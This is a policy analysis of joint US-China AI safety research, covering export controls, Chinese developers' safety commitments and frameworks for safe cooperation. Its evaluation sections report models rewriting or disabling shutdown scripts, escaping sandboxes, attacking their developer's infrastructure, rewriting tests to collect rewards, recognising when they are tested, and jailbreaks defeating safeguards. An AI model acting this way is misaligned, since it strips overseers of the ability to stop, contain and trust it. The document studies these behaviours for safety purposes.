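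The Chinese government is less eager for American chips than Chinese developers are. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, but Beijing delayed the purchases while officials debated whether they would deepen China's dependence on American technology (Lizzi Lee, in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*). In September the licensed chips were still held up (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). MacCarthy (2026) argues in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that the authorities do not want American chips in Chinese AI systems at all, because Washington could exploit the dependence at any time. Chips would therefore win more goodwill from developers than from the state. Delisting creates no such dependence, so it is probably the better inducement to compare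 joint research with.

Washington may offer neither chips nor delisting in return for safety. Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) rejects any deal that trades "chips for safety". Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) advises American officials to walk away if their counterparts want only such a trade, because a government that works on safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. Joint research may therefore be the only one of the three that anyone is willing to offer, which makes the comparison with chips less damaging to the case for it. But Sheehan's objection also applies to joint research if a Western government treats it as a reward for good behaviour.

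### The mismatch at Geneva

The two governments wanted different things from their first AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. China's co-chair was Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to Geopolitechs. Afterwards that department said China had expressed "a stern stance" on American restrictions, PBS reported.

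This contrast is slightly overstated. The White House (2024) listed China's science ministry, industry ministry, planning commission and internet regulator as participants, along with the diplomats. Some of these Chinese officials may well have been able to discuss testing, even if diplomats led the delegation. The American side included the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls that China had come to complain about.

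It had taken the Americans some effort to get the subject discussed at all. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China at the National Security Council under President Biden, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave them "the cold shoulder". Chinese officials resented the export controls and felt that competition over AI was intensifying. In Gewirtz's account, they later agreed to talk because other countries were looking to the two powers for leadership and because talking had little downside. Agreeing for those reasons doesn't show much interest in the talks themselves, and joint research would demand more of Beijing.

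Beijing's interest has probably grown since then. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Lee writes in the DigiChina forum that Chinese officials first treated the model as hype or a pretext for restricting China, but came to worry that American firms would keep such tools from China while Chinese networks stayed exposed to them. Lee thinks this gives China a real incentive to support common practices on misuse and crisis communication. However, access to the model or to the flaws it finds would address that fear most directly, and a joint project on alignment would provide neither.

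### What a joint project adds to the published papers

The economic case against the offer starts from the fact that a Chinese developer can read published safety research without helping to produce it. To find out what joining a project is worth, the developer has to subtract what it would have had anyway:

*Net value of joining = (results from the joint project − results from reading alone) − extra costs of joining*

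China's own ability is one of two things that shrink the first bracket. Shanghai AI Laboratory already runs OpenCompass, a testing framework that covers hundreds of benchmarks, according to Paul Triolo's part of the Asia Society account. Singer notes that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the laboratory's results on extreme risks similar to Anthropic's.

The way Western partners decide what to publish also limits what a joint project could add. If a technique made models 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, Sheehan suggests, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it, so they would have every reason to publish it. Dangerous material would be kept out of a joint project as well as out of print. Singer, for example, would bar each side from explaining how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, and from sharing specialist knowledge in fields such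 as biology. That leaves knowledge that is safe to share but that nobody has written down.

Suppose a Chinese developer is about to release a model and wants to know whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The developer can download a published test suite and run the tests itself, or spend a year on a joint project with a Western institute.

| | With the published suite | What the joint project might add |
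|---|---|---|
| Methods | The tasks, the scoring and the written instructions | Unpublished tasks, and approaches that failed |
| Model access | Full access to its own model | A foreign model for comparison |
| Computing power | Its own machines | Time on the partner's machines, if export rules allow it |
| Practical know-how | Whatever the designers wrote down | Practice beside experienced testers |
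| Recognition | Very little | Joint authorship, and a result foreign customers might trust |

Model access adds less than one might expect. Good testers need more than the public version of a model, as Triolo points out. For example, they need saved copies from different stages of training and records of the model's internal activity. But a Chinese developer testing its own model already has all of this. It lacks access to American models, because Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their services in China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). A university partner cannot lift those restrictions.

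Know-how is probably the most valuable thing joint research offers. Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese laboratories' testing for the gravest risks was "nowhere near the level" of American laboratories'. Chinese laboratories therefore have a good deal to learn, but Sheehan proposed sharing fairly general information about methods and explicitly excluded joint testing. Recognition could also be worth something to a commercial developer. Graylin reports that foreign customers provide a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue, and some may want evidence that a model is safe.

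Joint safety research would take up a Chinese developer's staff time, which is scarce because engineers already spend much of it adapting models to Chinese chips. The partner would see where the model fails, and might also learn which machines the developer trained it on. That would be dangerous for a company that reaches Nvidia chips through an offshore data centre, if the partner is American. The work also carries political risk, because people in China may ask why the company is helping a rival.

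In a hypothetical case, the published suite takes two engineers one month and reveals eight of the model's ten dangerous abilities, while the joint project takes four engineers one year and reveals nine. The developer could have found eight of those nine with the suite, so the joint project reveals only one more ability and takes 46 more months of engineers' time.

The ninth ability could matter enormously if it is the ability to shut down a power grid. But the victims of such an attack could be anywhere, so the developer would bear only a small part of the harm while paying for the whole search. A self-interested company will therefore do less of this work than the world needs. A Western institute could change this incentive by paying for the engineers itself, and it could reduce how much the developer has to disclose by studying an open-weight model that anyone can already inspect.

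The subtraction leaves out work that no country could do credibly alone, such as the verification methods that the scientists in Venice wanted researchers from several countries to develop together.

### The suspicion of containment

Joint safety research became politically riskier in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He also urged Washington to strengthen its chip controls on China. The state-backed Global Times replied that the essay's real purpose was "to attempt to curb China's AI development" and to shut China out of global AI governance, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

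Individual critics gave more detailed arguments in People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Technology commentator Xiang Ligang saw a contradiction in saying that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, saw a business motive. Liu argued that if people believe AI will decide the fate of nations, an AI company becomes strategic infrastructure and its valuation rises. Even Xiao Qian, who wants the two countries to set up a joint technical working group, distrusted Amodei's motives and said he sought restrictions to protect Anthropic's competitive advantage.

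The critics read the essay's main point correctly. Amodei wrote that the proposed measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly". That doesn't make the fear of AI a pretext, since a person can sincerely believe that a technology is dangerous and also want their own country to control it. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, thinks that many Chinese observers miss this possibility, looking for commercial or political motives and underestimating how much Americans such as Amodei mean what they say.

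Zhang also found the suspicion among engineers, who would have to do the joint work. In September Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote a blog post that spread widely in China. Liu did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make advanced AI available to everyone, and compared Anthropic controlling it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Comments on Chinese technology forums were overwhelmingly supportive. Liu is only one engineer, and specialises in making models run faster. The anger was also aimed at two American companies, so a British university might be received better. But an engineer at DeepSeek who proposed a joint project with Anthropic would now have a hard time justifying it.

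### Whether chip limits make testing worse

Several Chinese developers told Graylin that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, because laboratories short of it are more likely to cut corners. A laboratory tests a model on the same kind of chips that it uses to train the model and serve customers. When chips are scarce, testing takes chip time from work that earns money or improves the product, so managers will be tempted to test less. On this view, a government that offers joint safety research while restricting chip exports is withholding the computing power that developers need to apply the findings.

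Whether this matters depends on how much money and time testing takes. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that outside testing of a leading American model costs about $25 million, roughly a thousandth of the $25 billion or more it costs to train. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that testing slows development by forcing teams to coordinate and wait for one another, and that this delay matters more than the testing budget.

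These figures are for American companies. If a Chinese developer spent $250 million on training, the same $25 million of testing would add a tenth to that cost, so the complaint may be stronger in China than the American estimate suggests. But both sides of that debate say most of the burden comes from people and organisation, which extra chips would not directly relieve. The better version of the Chinese argument is that export controls force engineers to spend time making models work on Chinese hardware, which leaves them less time for testing.

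Sheehan suggested to ChinaTalk that Chinese laboratories do little voluntary testing for extreme risks because their government already imposes so many compliance duties. If he is right, a laboratory that received more chips would probably use them to train a larger model. Developers who blame weak testing on a lack of chips also want chips for other reasons, so their explanation should be discounted somewhat. A Western institute could test their sincerity by offering computing time that they could use only for evaluations.

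### Who the offer might still move

The best reply to the sceptics comes from the same trip to Shanghai, where several of Graylin's contacts volunteered support for an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He called this the most concrete opening for multilateral cooperation he found. Because nobody had prompted them, politeness is a less likely explanation than if they had said yes to a direct question. Adopting a standard is coordination rather than joint research, but researchers from both countries could work together to develop and check some of the tests it would need.

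Graylin's contacts doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Joint research has a modest advantage here over a promise of future chip licences, which a later administration could cancel. A scientist who spends six months in a foreign laboratory keeps what they learned even if the project collapses.

The ranking also describes what Chinese contacts wanted from the American government, and a scientist may want something different. Delisting Alibaba would not help a doctoral student at Fudan who needs a research post or a supervisor who knows elicitation. Joint research could matter to that student even if the sceptics are right that it is a weak inducement for the Ministry of Commerce. A university can make the student an offer before the chip dispute is settled, though either government could still obstruct it.

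Joint research could also form part of a larger bargain. Graylin proposes a conditional trial delisting of a few non-sensitive companies, along with a shared vocabulary for incidents and a set of tests that both countries recognise. He accepts the sceptics' point that Beijing would give up little and Washington something real, but thinks the deal would still leave both sides better able to check on each other. The delisting would attract the ministries, and the tests would give the researchers work to do. Without the delisting, a Western institute might still find willing scientists and get better tests, but it shouldn't expect the Chinese government to change its policy in return.

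## How Chinese developers treat safety research

A Chinese developer that sees little use in safety research is unlikely to lend engineers to a foreign safety project. Supporters of joint research can cite several rounds of public promises and, since summer 2026, outside tests and more cautious releases, while sceptics can cite how little most developers publish about the safety of their models.

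### What the companies promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The sixteen companies that signed promised to attack their own models in search of serious threats (red-teaming) and to be open about what the models can and cannot do. Most importantly, they promised to set red lines for dangerous abilities and decide in advance what to do if a model reached one. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies, and *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) cautions that those companies were not necessarily uninterested.

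That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic counterpart to the Seoul commitments. It came from an industry alliance under the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research body. Some of the wording is identical, and as in Seoul, the signatories promised red-teaming, openness and an internal structure for safety. They also accepted fuller duties to protect data and infrastructure and to take suitable precautions with open-source projects. But the document emphasizes red lines much less. Singer suggests that they may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted to show it was embracing AI.

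The Chinese text gave its signatories less reason to want better evaluation science because it did not emphasize red lines. A company that has drawn a red line needs a reliable test of whether its model has crossed it, and such tests are hard to build. If a company has promised only to red-team its models, it can stop looking for problems whenever it likes.

The companies renewed these promises in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, this time under CnAISDA, the network that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the new version as putting slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek did not sign it, and the reason is unclear.

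A company could keep all of these promises without working with foreigners. The Seoul and December 2024 texts both mention the need for more basic research on the risks of large models, which a developer can do in its own laboratory. The 2025 version's language on international cooperation comes closest to an offer of joint work, but a company could probably satisfy it by sending someone to a conference.

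Signing also has a domestic use. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides the alliance, whose recommendations in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs early may hope to shape rules that it expects to face anyway. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #26* reported that thirteen companies signed further commitments in February 2026, on AI agents that carry out tasks for a user. Within weeks, several government agencies issued warnings about OpenClaw, a popular agent.

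### Whether they kept the promises

No Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments when AI Frontiers reviewed them after the 2025 conference. Western companies' compliance was also uneven, though at least 12 companies worldwide had published frameworks for managing frontier risks by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). That December, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Zhipu with sharing more about how it assesses risk, but noted that companies' disclosures still neglected key categories.

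The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It matched a published safety result to only 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of those 31 had a result available by launch day. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

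A count that begins in 2021 presumably includes many models too weak to be dangerous. Developers may also have run tests and kept the results private, but the companies had promised transparency, which private tests don't provide.

Two months after the count ended, Tencent published an 81-page system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for its new Hy4 model. The card included outside evaluations of frontier risks, which *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes as a first for a major Chinese AI company. In December, DeepSeek published a policy for assessing and reducing the risks of its models, with stricter safety requirements for releasing the most advanced ones, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) in the Global Times.

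DeepSeek's policy sounds much like what the Seoul signatories promised, but DeepSeek did not sign at Seoul and was missing from the 2025 renewal. So a Western institute choosing a partner should give little weight to which developers signed these commitments.

### What the companies did in 2026

Most of the company measures in the table below date from August 2026 or later. Besides Thorbecke and Ma, the sources are Chang's *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (2026) and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, which reported on ByteDance, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot.

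| Developer | Steps in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | Added guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed |
| ByteDance | Set up a new safety department |
| DeepSeek | Worked on reward hacking by agents, paid for an outside assessment of V4 Pro, and published its risk policy |
| MiniMax | Withheld some abilities of its M4 model from the public version |
| Moonshot | Reduced the cyberattack abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
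| Tencent | Limited the cybersecurity data used to train Hy4, let outside firms test it, and published the system card |
| Zhipu | Reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and released its weights in stages |

Some of these steps carry a commercial risk. Chinese developers compete partly by giving their model weights away, so Zhipu risked losing users to a rival when it released GLM-5.3 in stages. The delay has a clear safety purpose, since nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. Setting up a department is weaker evidence of a commitment to safety, because ByteDance's new staff could work on loss of control or just check that chatbots follow the state's content rules.

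DeepSeek's work on reward hacking is the closest in the table to alignment research. A developer trains an agent by rewarding it for completing tasks, and the agent sometimes finds a way to collect the reward without doing the work, such as rewriting a test so that faulty code passes. Safety researchers worry about this because an agent that cheats on small tasks may also cheat when the stakes are higher. DeepSeek has a simpler commercial reason to care, since customers won't pay for an agent that makes broken software look fixed.

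Most of the other measures make misuse harder, which often requires developers to hold back more than it requires new research. Tencent, for example, could leave cybersecurity material out of its training data without a foreign partner. Loss of control is a harder problem because nobody yet has a dependable way to prevent it, so a developer that took it seriously would have more reason to want outside help.

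### What the tests found

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform offers a way to check whether these efforts are working. It tests Chinese and foreign models with benchmarks and red-teaming, and tracks a risk index in four areas. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, from the platform's first year, reports that the highest index reached by any model rose within twelve months by 31 per cent for cyberattack, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. The indices for GPT and Claude models stayed low. Those for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen spiked early and then declined in some areas.

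The results for the first quarter of 2026 fit the pattern of company measures. Concordia AI reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. But it had launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, so changes in the tests may explain part of the rise.

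In November Concordia AI published a much closer study of a single model, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek paid for the work, but the two sides fixed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not review, change or veto the findings. The testers compared the August version of V4 Pro with the April version and with models from Zhipu, Moonshot and OpenAI. They covered cyberattack, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and ran the model with and without additional guardrails.

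V4 Pro was less dangerous than the best open and closed models in all five areas, and safer than its predecessor. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks and could help with laboratory problems.

The safeguards were less reassuring. When attackers adapted their prompts to get past them, V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points. In tests of loss of control, the model rewrote the scripts that would have shut it down in 40 per cent of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 per cent with them. Because the model is open-weight, anyone who runs their own copy can leave the guardrails off.

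Another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, got a similar figure from a different DeepSeek model without DeepSeek's funding or help. Its researchers ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash through the public interface in October. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent. They thought the model's drive to finish a task could override its caution, which is less alarming than a wish to survive but could still cause an accident.

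Both groups warned that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested, so the true rates could be higher. Concordia AI saw this most often on some of the best-known benchmarks, including one for resistance to shutdown.

DeepSeek deserves some credit for paying for a study that it could not veto, but the study required little cooperation from its engineers. Concordia AI worked through the model's interface, without seeing the training data or the model's internal activity, and published its findings about three months after the release of the version it tested. Tencent went further in one respect. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent worked with Fangcun and a firm called Alice to test Hy4 before release, when the results could still have changed the model. Neither arrangement was joint research, because the developer bought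 a service.

### What foreigners can test without a partner

Foreign researchers already study Chinese models. Stan reports that the American research group FAR.AI stress-tested V4 Pro and found its built-in safeguards "brittle" across high-risk areas. In May 2026 the AI centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests models for the US government, published an evaluation of DeepSeek.

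Moonshot's Kimi K3 attracted attention in August, when it got around the limits of a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says the sandbox belonged to Britain's AI Security Institute. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that the American company Frontier Security found that K3 had exploited a sandbox loophole during cybersecurity testing. The two accounts may describe the same episode. By late October, Moonshot was limiting what Kimi models could do in cyberattacks, though there is no evidence that the foreign test prompted the limits.

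Open weights make much of this work possible. A researcher in London can download a Chinese model, remove its safeguards, record its internal activity and retrain it without asking the developer, who can then read the published results. Both sides therefore get much of what a partnership would offer without having to arrange one, though Chinese researchers can't study closed American models in the same way.

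A partnership would still give outsiders more than the final weights. They could examine the training data, the next model before its release, and the guardrails that a company runs on its own servers, which made so much difference to V4 Pro. A Western institute could also promise to report flaws privately before launch, which some developers might prefer to reading about them in the press.

The supply of open models may also shrink. Alibaba now keeps its most powerful version closed. MiniMax will provide the abilities it withheld from M4 only to a limited group of approved research institutions in China, so foreigners can't study them. If more developers follow, Western researchers will need a Chinese partner for work they can now do alone.

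### Shanghai AI Laboratory and the state's testers

The most developed safety research in China is at Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. The framework covers seven areas, including biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication, and AI that carries out AI research without control. In each area the laboratory sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line beyond which the risk is intolerable. A model below the yellow line is fit for routine use with monitoring. Crossing the yellow line calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and crossing the red line means suspending development or deployment.

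The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models against these lines and found that none had crossed a red line. In a later round it added 17 complex cyberattack scenarios and studied agents that change as they collect memories and tools. It also found that contaminating as little as 1 to 5 per cent of a model's training data could make it dishonest on unrelated subjects. That result would interest any developer that trains on text from the open internet.

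It also worked with two Chinese partners to build PACEbench, a test in which a model has to attack several connected machines without knowing which ones are vulnerable. Seven leading models of 2025 succeeded at some simple attacks, but none got past real defences such as web application firewalls, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. Newer models may well do better.

AI Frontiers notes that the laboratory runs some of its evaluations on Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute. A joint project could therefore start with tools that both teams already know. But the laboratory adopted Inspect without a joint project, which also shows how much a Chinese institution can gain without one.

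The laboratory's main weakness as a partner is that it combines several roles. It trains its own InternLM models, receives government support, has commercial operations and may evaluate its competitors. Training models gives its staff skills that outside testers lack, but a rival developer may hesitate to show it an unreleased model. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it could demand such access from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model. A foreign institute that worked with it would gain skilled colleagues but probably not access to the commercial laboratories.

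The laboratory does influence standards. In March 2026 China's main standards body for AI safety set up a working group under the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen. At the group's first meeting, Zhou proposed exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. If a tester's method became part of a Chinese standard, it would affect every developer that had to meet the standard, including those that would never join a foreign project.

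CAICT, one of whose experts is a vice-chair of the group, has tested commercial models. In late 2025 it published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, rating nine as medium risk and two as high. People without expertise got working attack code from the models in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models resisted only 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes. *AI Safety in China #24* also notes that CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Three months later CAICT added deception and loss of control to its benchmark, but it was unclear when it would publish results for them.

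### Duty or interest

When Graylin and colleagues visited Shanghai in July 2026, Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of following government rules. They found the rules burdensome and mostly did not prioritize loss of control. Regulators cared mainly about information security and politically sensitive content. Companies took most of their safety steps after that visit, so the finding may be out of date, but it is a reason to check whether official pressure prompted those steps.

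In May 2026, Chinese regulators issued guidelines requiring developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The government's AI safety framework has included a loss-of-control scenario since 2024. Its third version, from September 2026, warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and asks whether this could exceed human control. Officials have since announced plans for a law covering the whole life of an AI system. A developer could have published a risk policy in autumn 2026 simply because it expected the state to require one soon.

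Even a company that wants only to comply may need research, because it can't block improper behaviour by an agent without a way to detect it, and current methods are unreliable. Chinese standards also let developers commission outside assessments, which creates a market for testers. But compliance in China covers more than catastrophic risks, which makes it harder for a Western partner to help. CAICT observed that foreign evaluations tend to concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on domestic laws, policies and values. A British institute could help a developer test for deception, but it would have little to contribute on political content and would probably refuse to work on it.

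Other evidence points to real concern inside the companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, co-authored a recent paper warning that agents can behave in "untrustworthy" ways. Tang Jie of Zhipu, who has long supported international cooperation, said it would be needed to make self-improving AI safe for the whole world.

Direct experience of AI risks may persuade more developers than argument does. In the autumn Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk American companies were debating. Xu said Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". MiniMax seems to have encountered such risks with M4. While testing and training the model, the company found that it could break some published cryptographic schemes, escape a sandbox and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened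 its defences as a result. Such experience gives a developer a practical reason to want better containment, regardless of what its regulator requires.

On balance, the signs of change are real but recent, and they show that developers are more interested in testing and restricting models than in safety research. Few of the measures would have required a company to share anything with foreigners.

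### Which developers look like partners

State-backed laboratories still look like the most natural partners for evaluation science. Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes its methods, and its director wants Chinese and foreign results to be accepted both in China and abroad. CAICT is less advanced on frontier risks but has direct access to the regulators.

Among the commercial developers, Zhipu and DeepSeek seem the most plausible partners for joint research. Zhipu signed the safety commitments at Seoul, and Tang has called for international cooperation since 2024. DeepSeek has engaged less with outsiders, but it has worked on an alignment problem and accepted an outside study that it could not control. Its engineers might be interested in a project on reward hacking because the result would improve the product. Tencent is more likely to hire outside testers than to coauthor research with them.

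There is less reason to approach Moonshot, Alibaba or MiniMax about joint research. Their restrictions on what users can do with some of their models are useful but show little interest in working with outsiders. MiniMax has moved further from such work by reserving the abilities most worth studying for Chinese institutions. ByteDance is hard to assess until the role of its new department is clearer.

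The independent testers may be easier partners than the developers. Concordia AI and Fangcun have no model to sell, and both have published unwelcome results about DeepSeek. Concordia AI has also taken part in a European AI Office workshop on requirements for outside evaluators. It depends partly on fees from the companies it tests, so a foreign partner would want terms like those of the V4 Pro study. DeepSeek has hired Concordia AI and Tencent has worked with Fangcun, so if a Western institute developed a better test with either group, the test could reach a major Chinese developer without that company's engineers having to join the project.

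## What alignment and evaluation research rivals can share

Even willing Chinese testers and developers need a joint project that is worth their time, and both governments have to be able to accept what the other side learns from it. These conditions would conflict if only the dangerous research were valuable, because any offer of joint work would then be either unattractive or unsafe.

### Four risks in four areas

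In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues published the most systematic study of what could go wrong when rivals cooperate on technical AI safety research. They describe four risks. A joint project could advance AI capabilities generally, making models everywhere more powerful and perhaps more dangerous, or it could advance the rival's capabilities in particular. It could also expose sensitive information about something other than AI. For example, a study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of where that infrastructure is weak. Finally, a partner could use the project for sabotage, such as by planting a hidden flaw in software that both sides will use.

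A general advance in capabilities is different from an advance for the rival. If a project makes every model in the world equally more capable, neither country gains on the other, but everyone may be less safe. That could be a reason for a country not to do the research even on its own. If only the country that is behind learns something from the project, the best models stay as they are and the gap between the countries narrows, which is what worries a government that thinks it is ahead.

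Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of research against these risks, with a written reason for each rating.

| Area | Advances capabilities generally | Advances the rival | Exposes sensitive information | Opening for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
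| Evaluation | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

*Verification* means checking a claim that someone has already made. Confirming that a developer trained a model on the dataset it named is verification, whereas finding out what data it used is an investigation. Verification reveals little beyond what both sides already know. The Open Skies Treaty relied on the same idea by letting countries fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Most of the remaining risk comes from building and using the checking equipment. Inspectors who count chips in a data centre will also see its security systems, and a partner who helps design a device could hide a flaw that lets its own side fake compliance.

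*Protocols* are written procedures, such as a safety framework that sets out when a developer should stop, or a definition of an AI incident. They score lowest on every risk because they record what all the parties already know. The main hazard is political, because states and companies have used standard-setting to favour their own interests.

*Infrastructure* covers shared tools and machines. Software for running tests, such as Inspect from Britain's AI Security Institute, is fairly harmless to share. A shared computing cluster is riskier because a partner could use it to train a dangerous model, although the other partners would be more likely to notice than if that partner used its own machines.

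The risk of working together varies more within *evaluation* than within any other area. Two teams can design a benchmark together without much danger. But a test for dangerous abilities may contain specialist knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, and a joint testing exercise may give a partner access to an unreleased model.

Bucknall and colleagues concluded that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and protocols, but need not avoid the other two areas. They rated every risk in every area as moderate or lower. These judgements apply to broad areas, so a careless verification project could still be more dangerous than a careful evaluation project.

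Bucknall and colleagues also did not assess the benefits of cooperating in any area, so their study covers only half of the decision. This omission matters most for protocols, which are safe because the partners exchange almost no new knowledge. For the same reason, a Chinese scientist would learn little from writing one. The scientist might gain some influence over the rules, but a government could offer that influence at a standards meeting without any joint research.

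Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint research on protocols for protecting model weights from theft, including ways for an outsider to confirm that the protection is adequate without seeing the weights. This work may be more useful to Chinese developers than it was in 2025. A developer that publishes its weights has no use for it, but Alibaba and MiniMax now withhold some of their most powerful capabilities.

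Later work has begun to estimate the benefits. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development by a leading country and a follower, with and without an agreement to do the same amount of safety research. With a 36-month pause, matched safety research lowers the modelled probability of a global catastrophe from 2.3 per cent to 1.6 per cent. The relative reduction is 39 per cent for a 24-month pause and 22 per cent for a 12-month one.

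The result supports the idea that the leader benefits when its rival knows more about safety. But the two countries could match each other's research in separate laboratories, so the result provides little evidence about the value of working together. The model also leaves out the main risk of sharing, because in its equations safety research has no effect on how fast the follower's capabilities grow. Sceptics of cooperation dispute that assumption.

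*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is more optimistic about sharing evaluation research than Bucknall and colleagues were. It builds on their study, but its list of work that competitors can share includes certain risk evaluations and the thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable, as well as verification. Its summary for policymakers says that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn has "little to no competitive cost". It makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which could cover much of what a laboratory knows about testing. Bucknall and his co-author Saad Siddiqui both contributed to the document, so it is not a fully independent check on their framework.

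### The nuclear lock precedent

Supporters of sharing safety technology with a rival often cite the permissive action link, the nuclear lock that the United States described to the Soviet Union in the 1960s. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapon.

Jeffrey Ding examined this case in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), along with other American attempts to cooperate with Russia and China on nuclear safety, some of which failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises his argument that the outcome depends on how complex the technology is and how far the two sides trust each other. A country can share a simple device by describing it. Sharing a complex one requires much more trust, because engineers from both sides have to work closely together and each side risks exposing secrets.

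Joint safety research is hard to offer as a benefit. A safety idea simple enough to describe to a rival is usually simple enough to publish, in which case the Chinese partner does not need a joint project. According to Ding, sharing knowledge that people can only pick up by working together requires trust that Washington and Beijing lack.

However, earlier contact can build trust. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that American and Soviet experts had already dealt with each other before the United States shared the locks. A lack of such contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances favoured it. On this view, a modest project on a harmless subject could be worthwhile mainly because it prepares people for a more important one.

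The record of nuclear cooperation between the United States and China gives this some support. The two countries opened a Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security outside Beijing about ten years ago. Their rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security, but experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), an American group that works on nuclear risks. The contacts have therefore outlasted the official programme, although a discussion among experts is presumably much less than the centre's founders intended.

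The analogy with AI fails in several ways. A lock on a warhead does not make the explosion bigger, but a technique that changes how a model behaves may also make the model more useful. The United States also had a working lock to describe, whereas nobody has a dependable method for keeping an advanced AI system under control. Researchers would have to discover one before they could share it.

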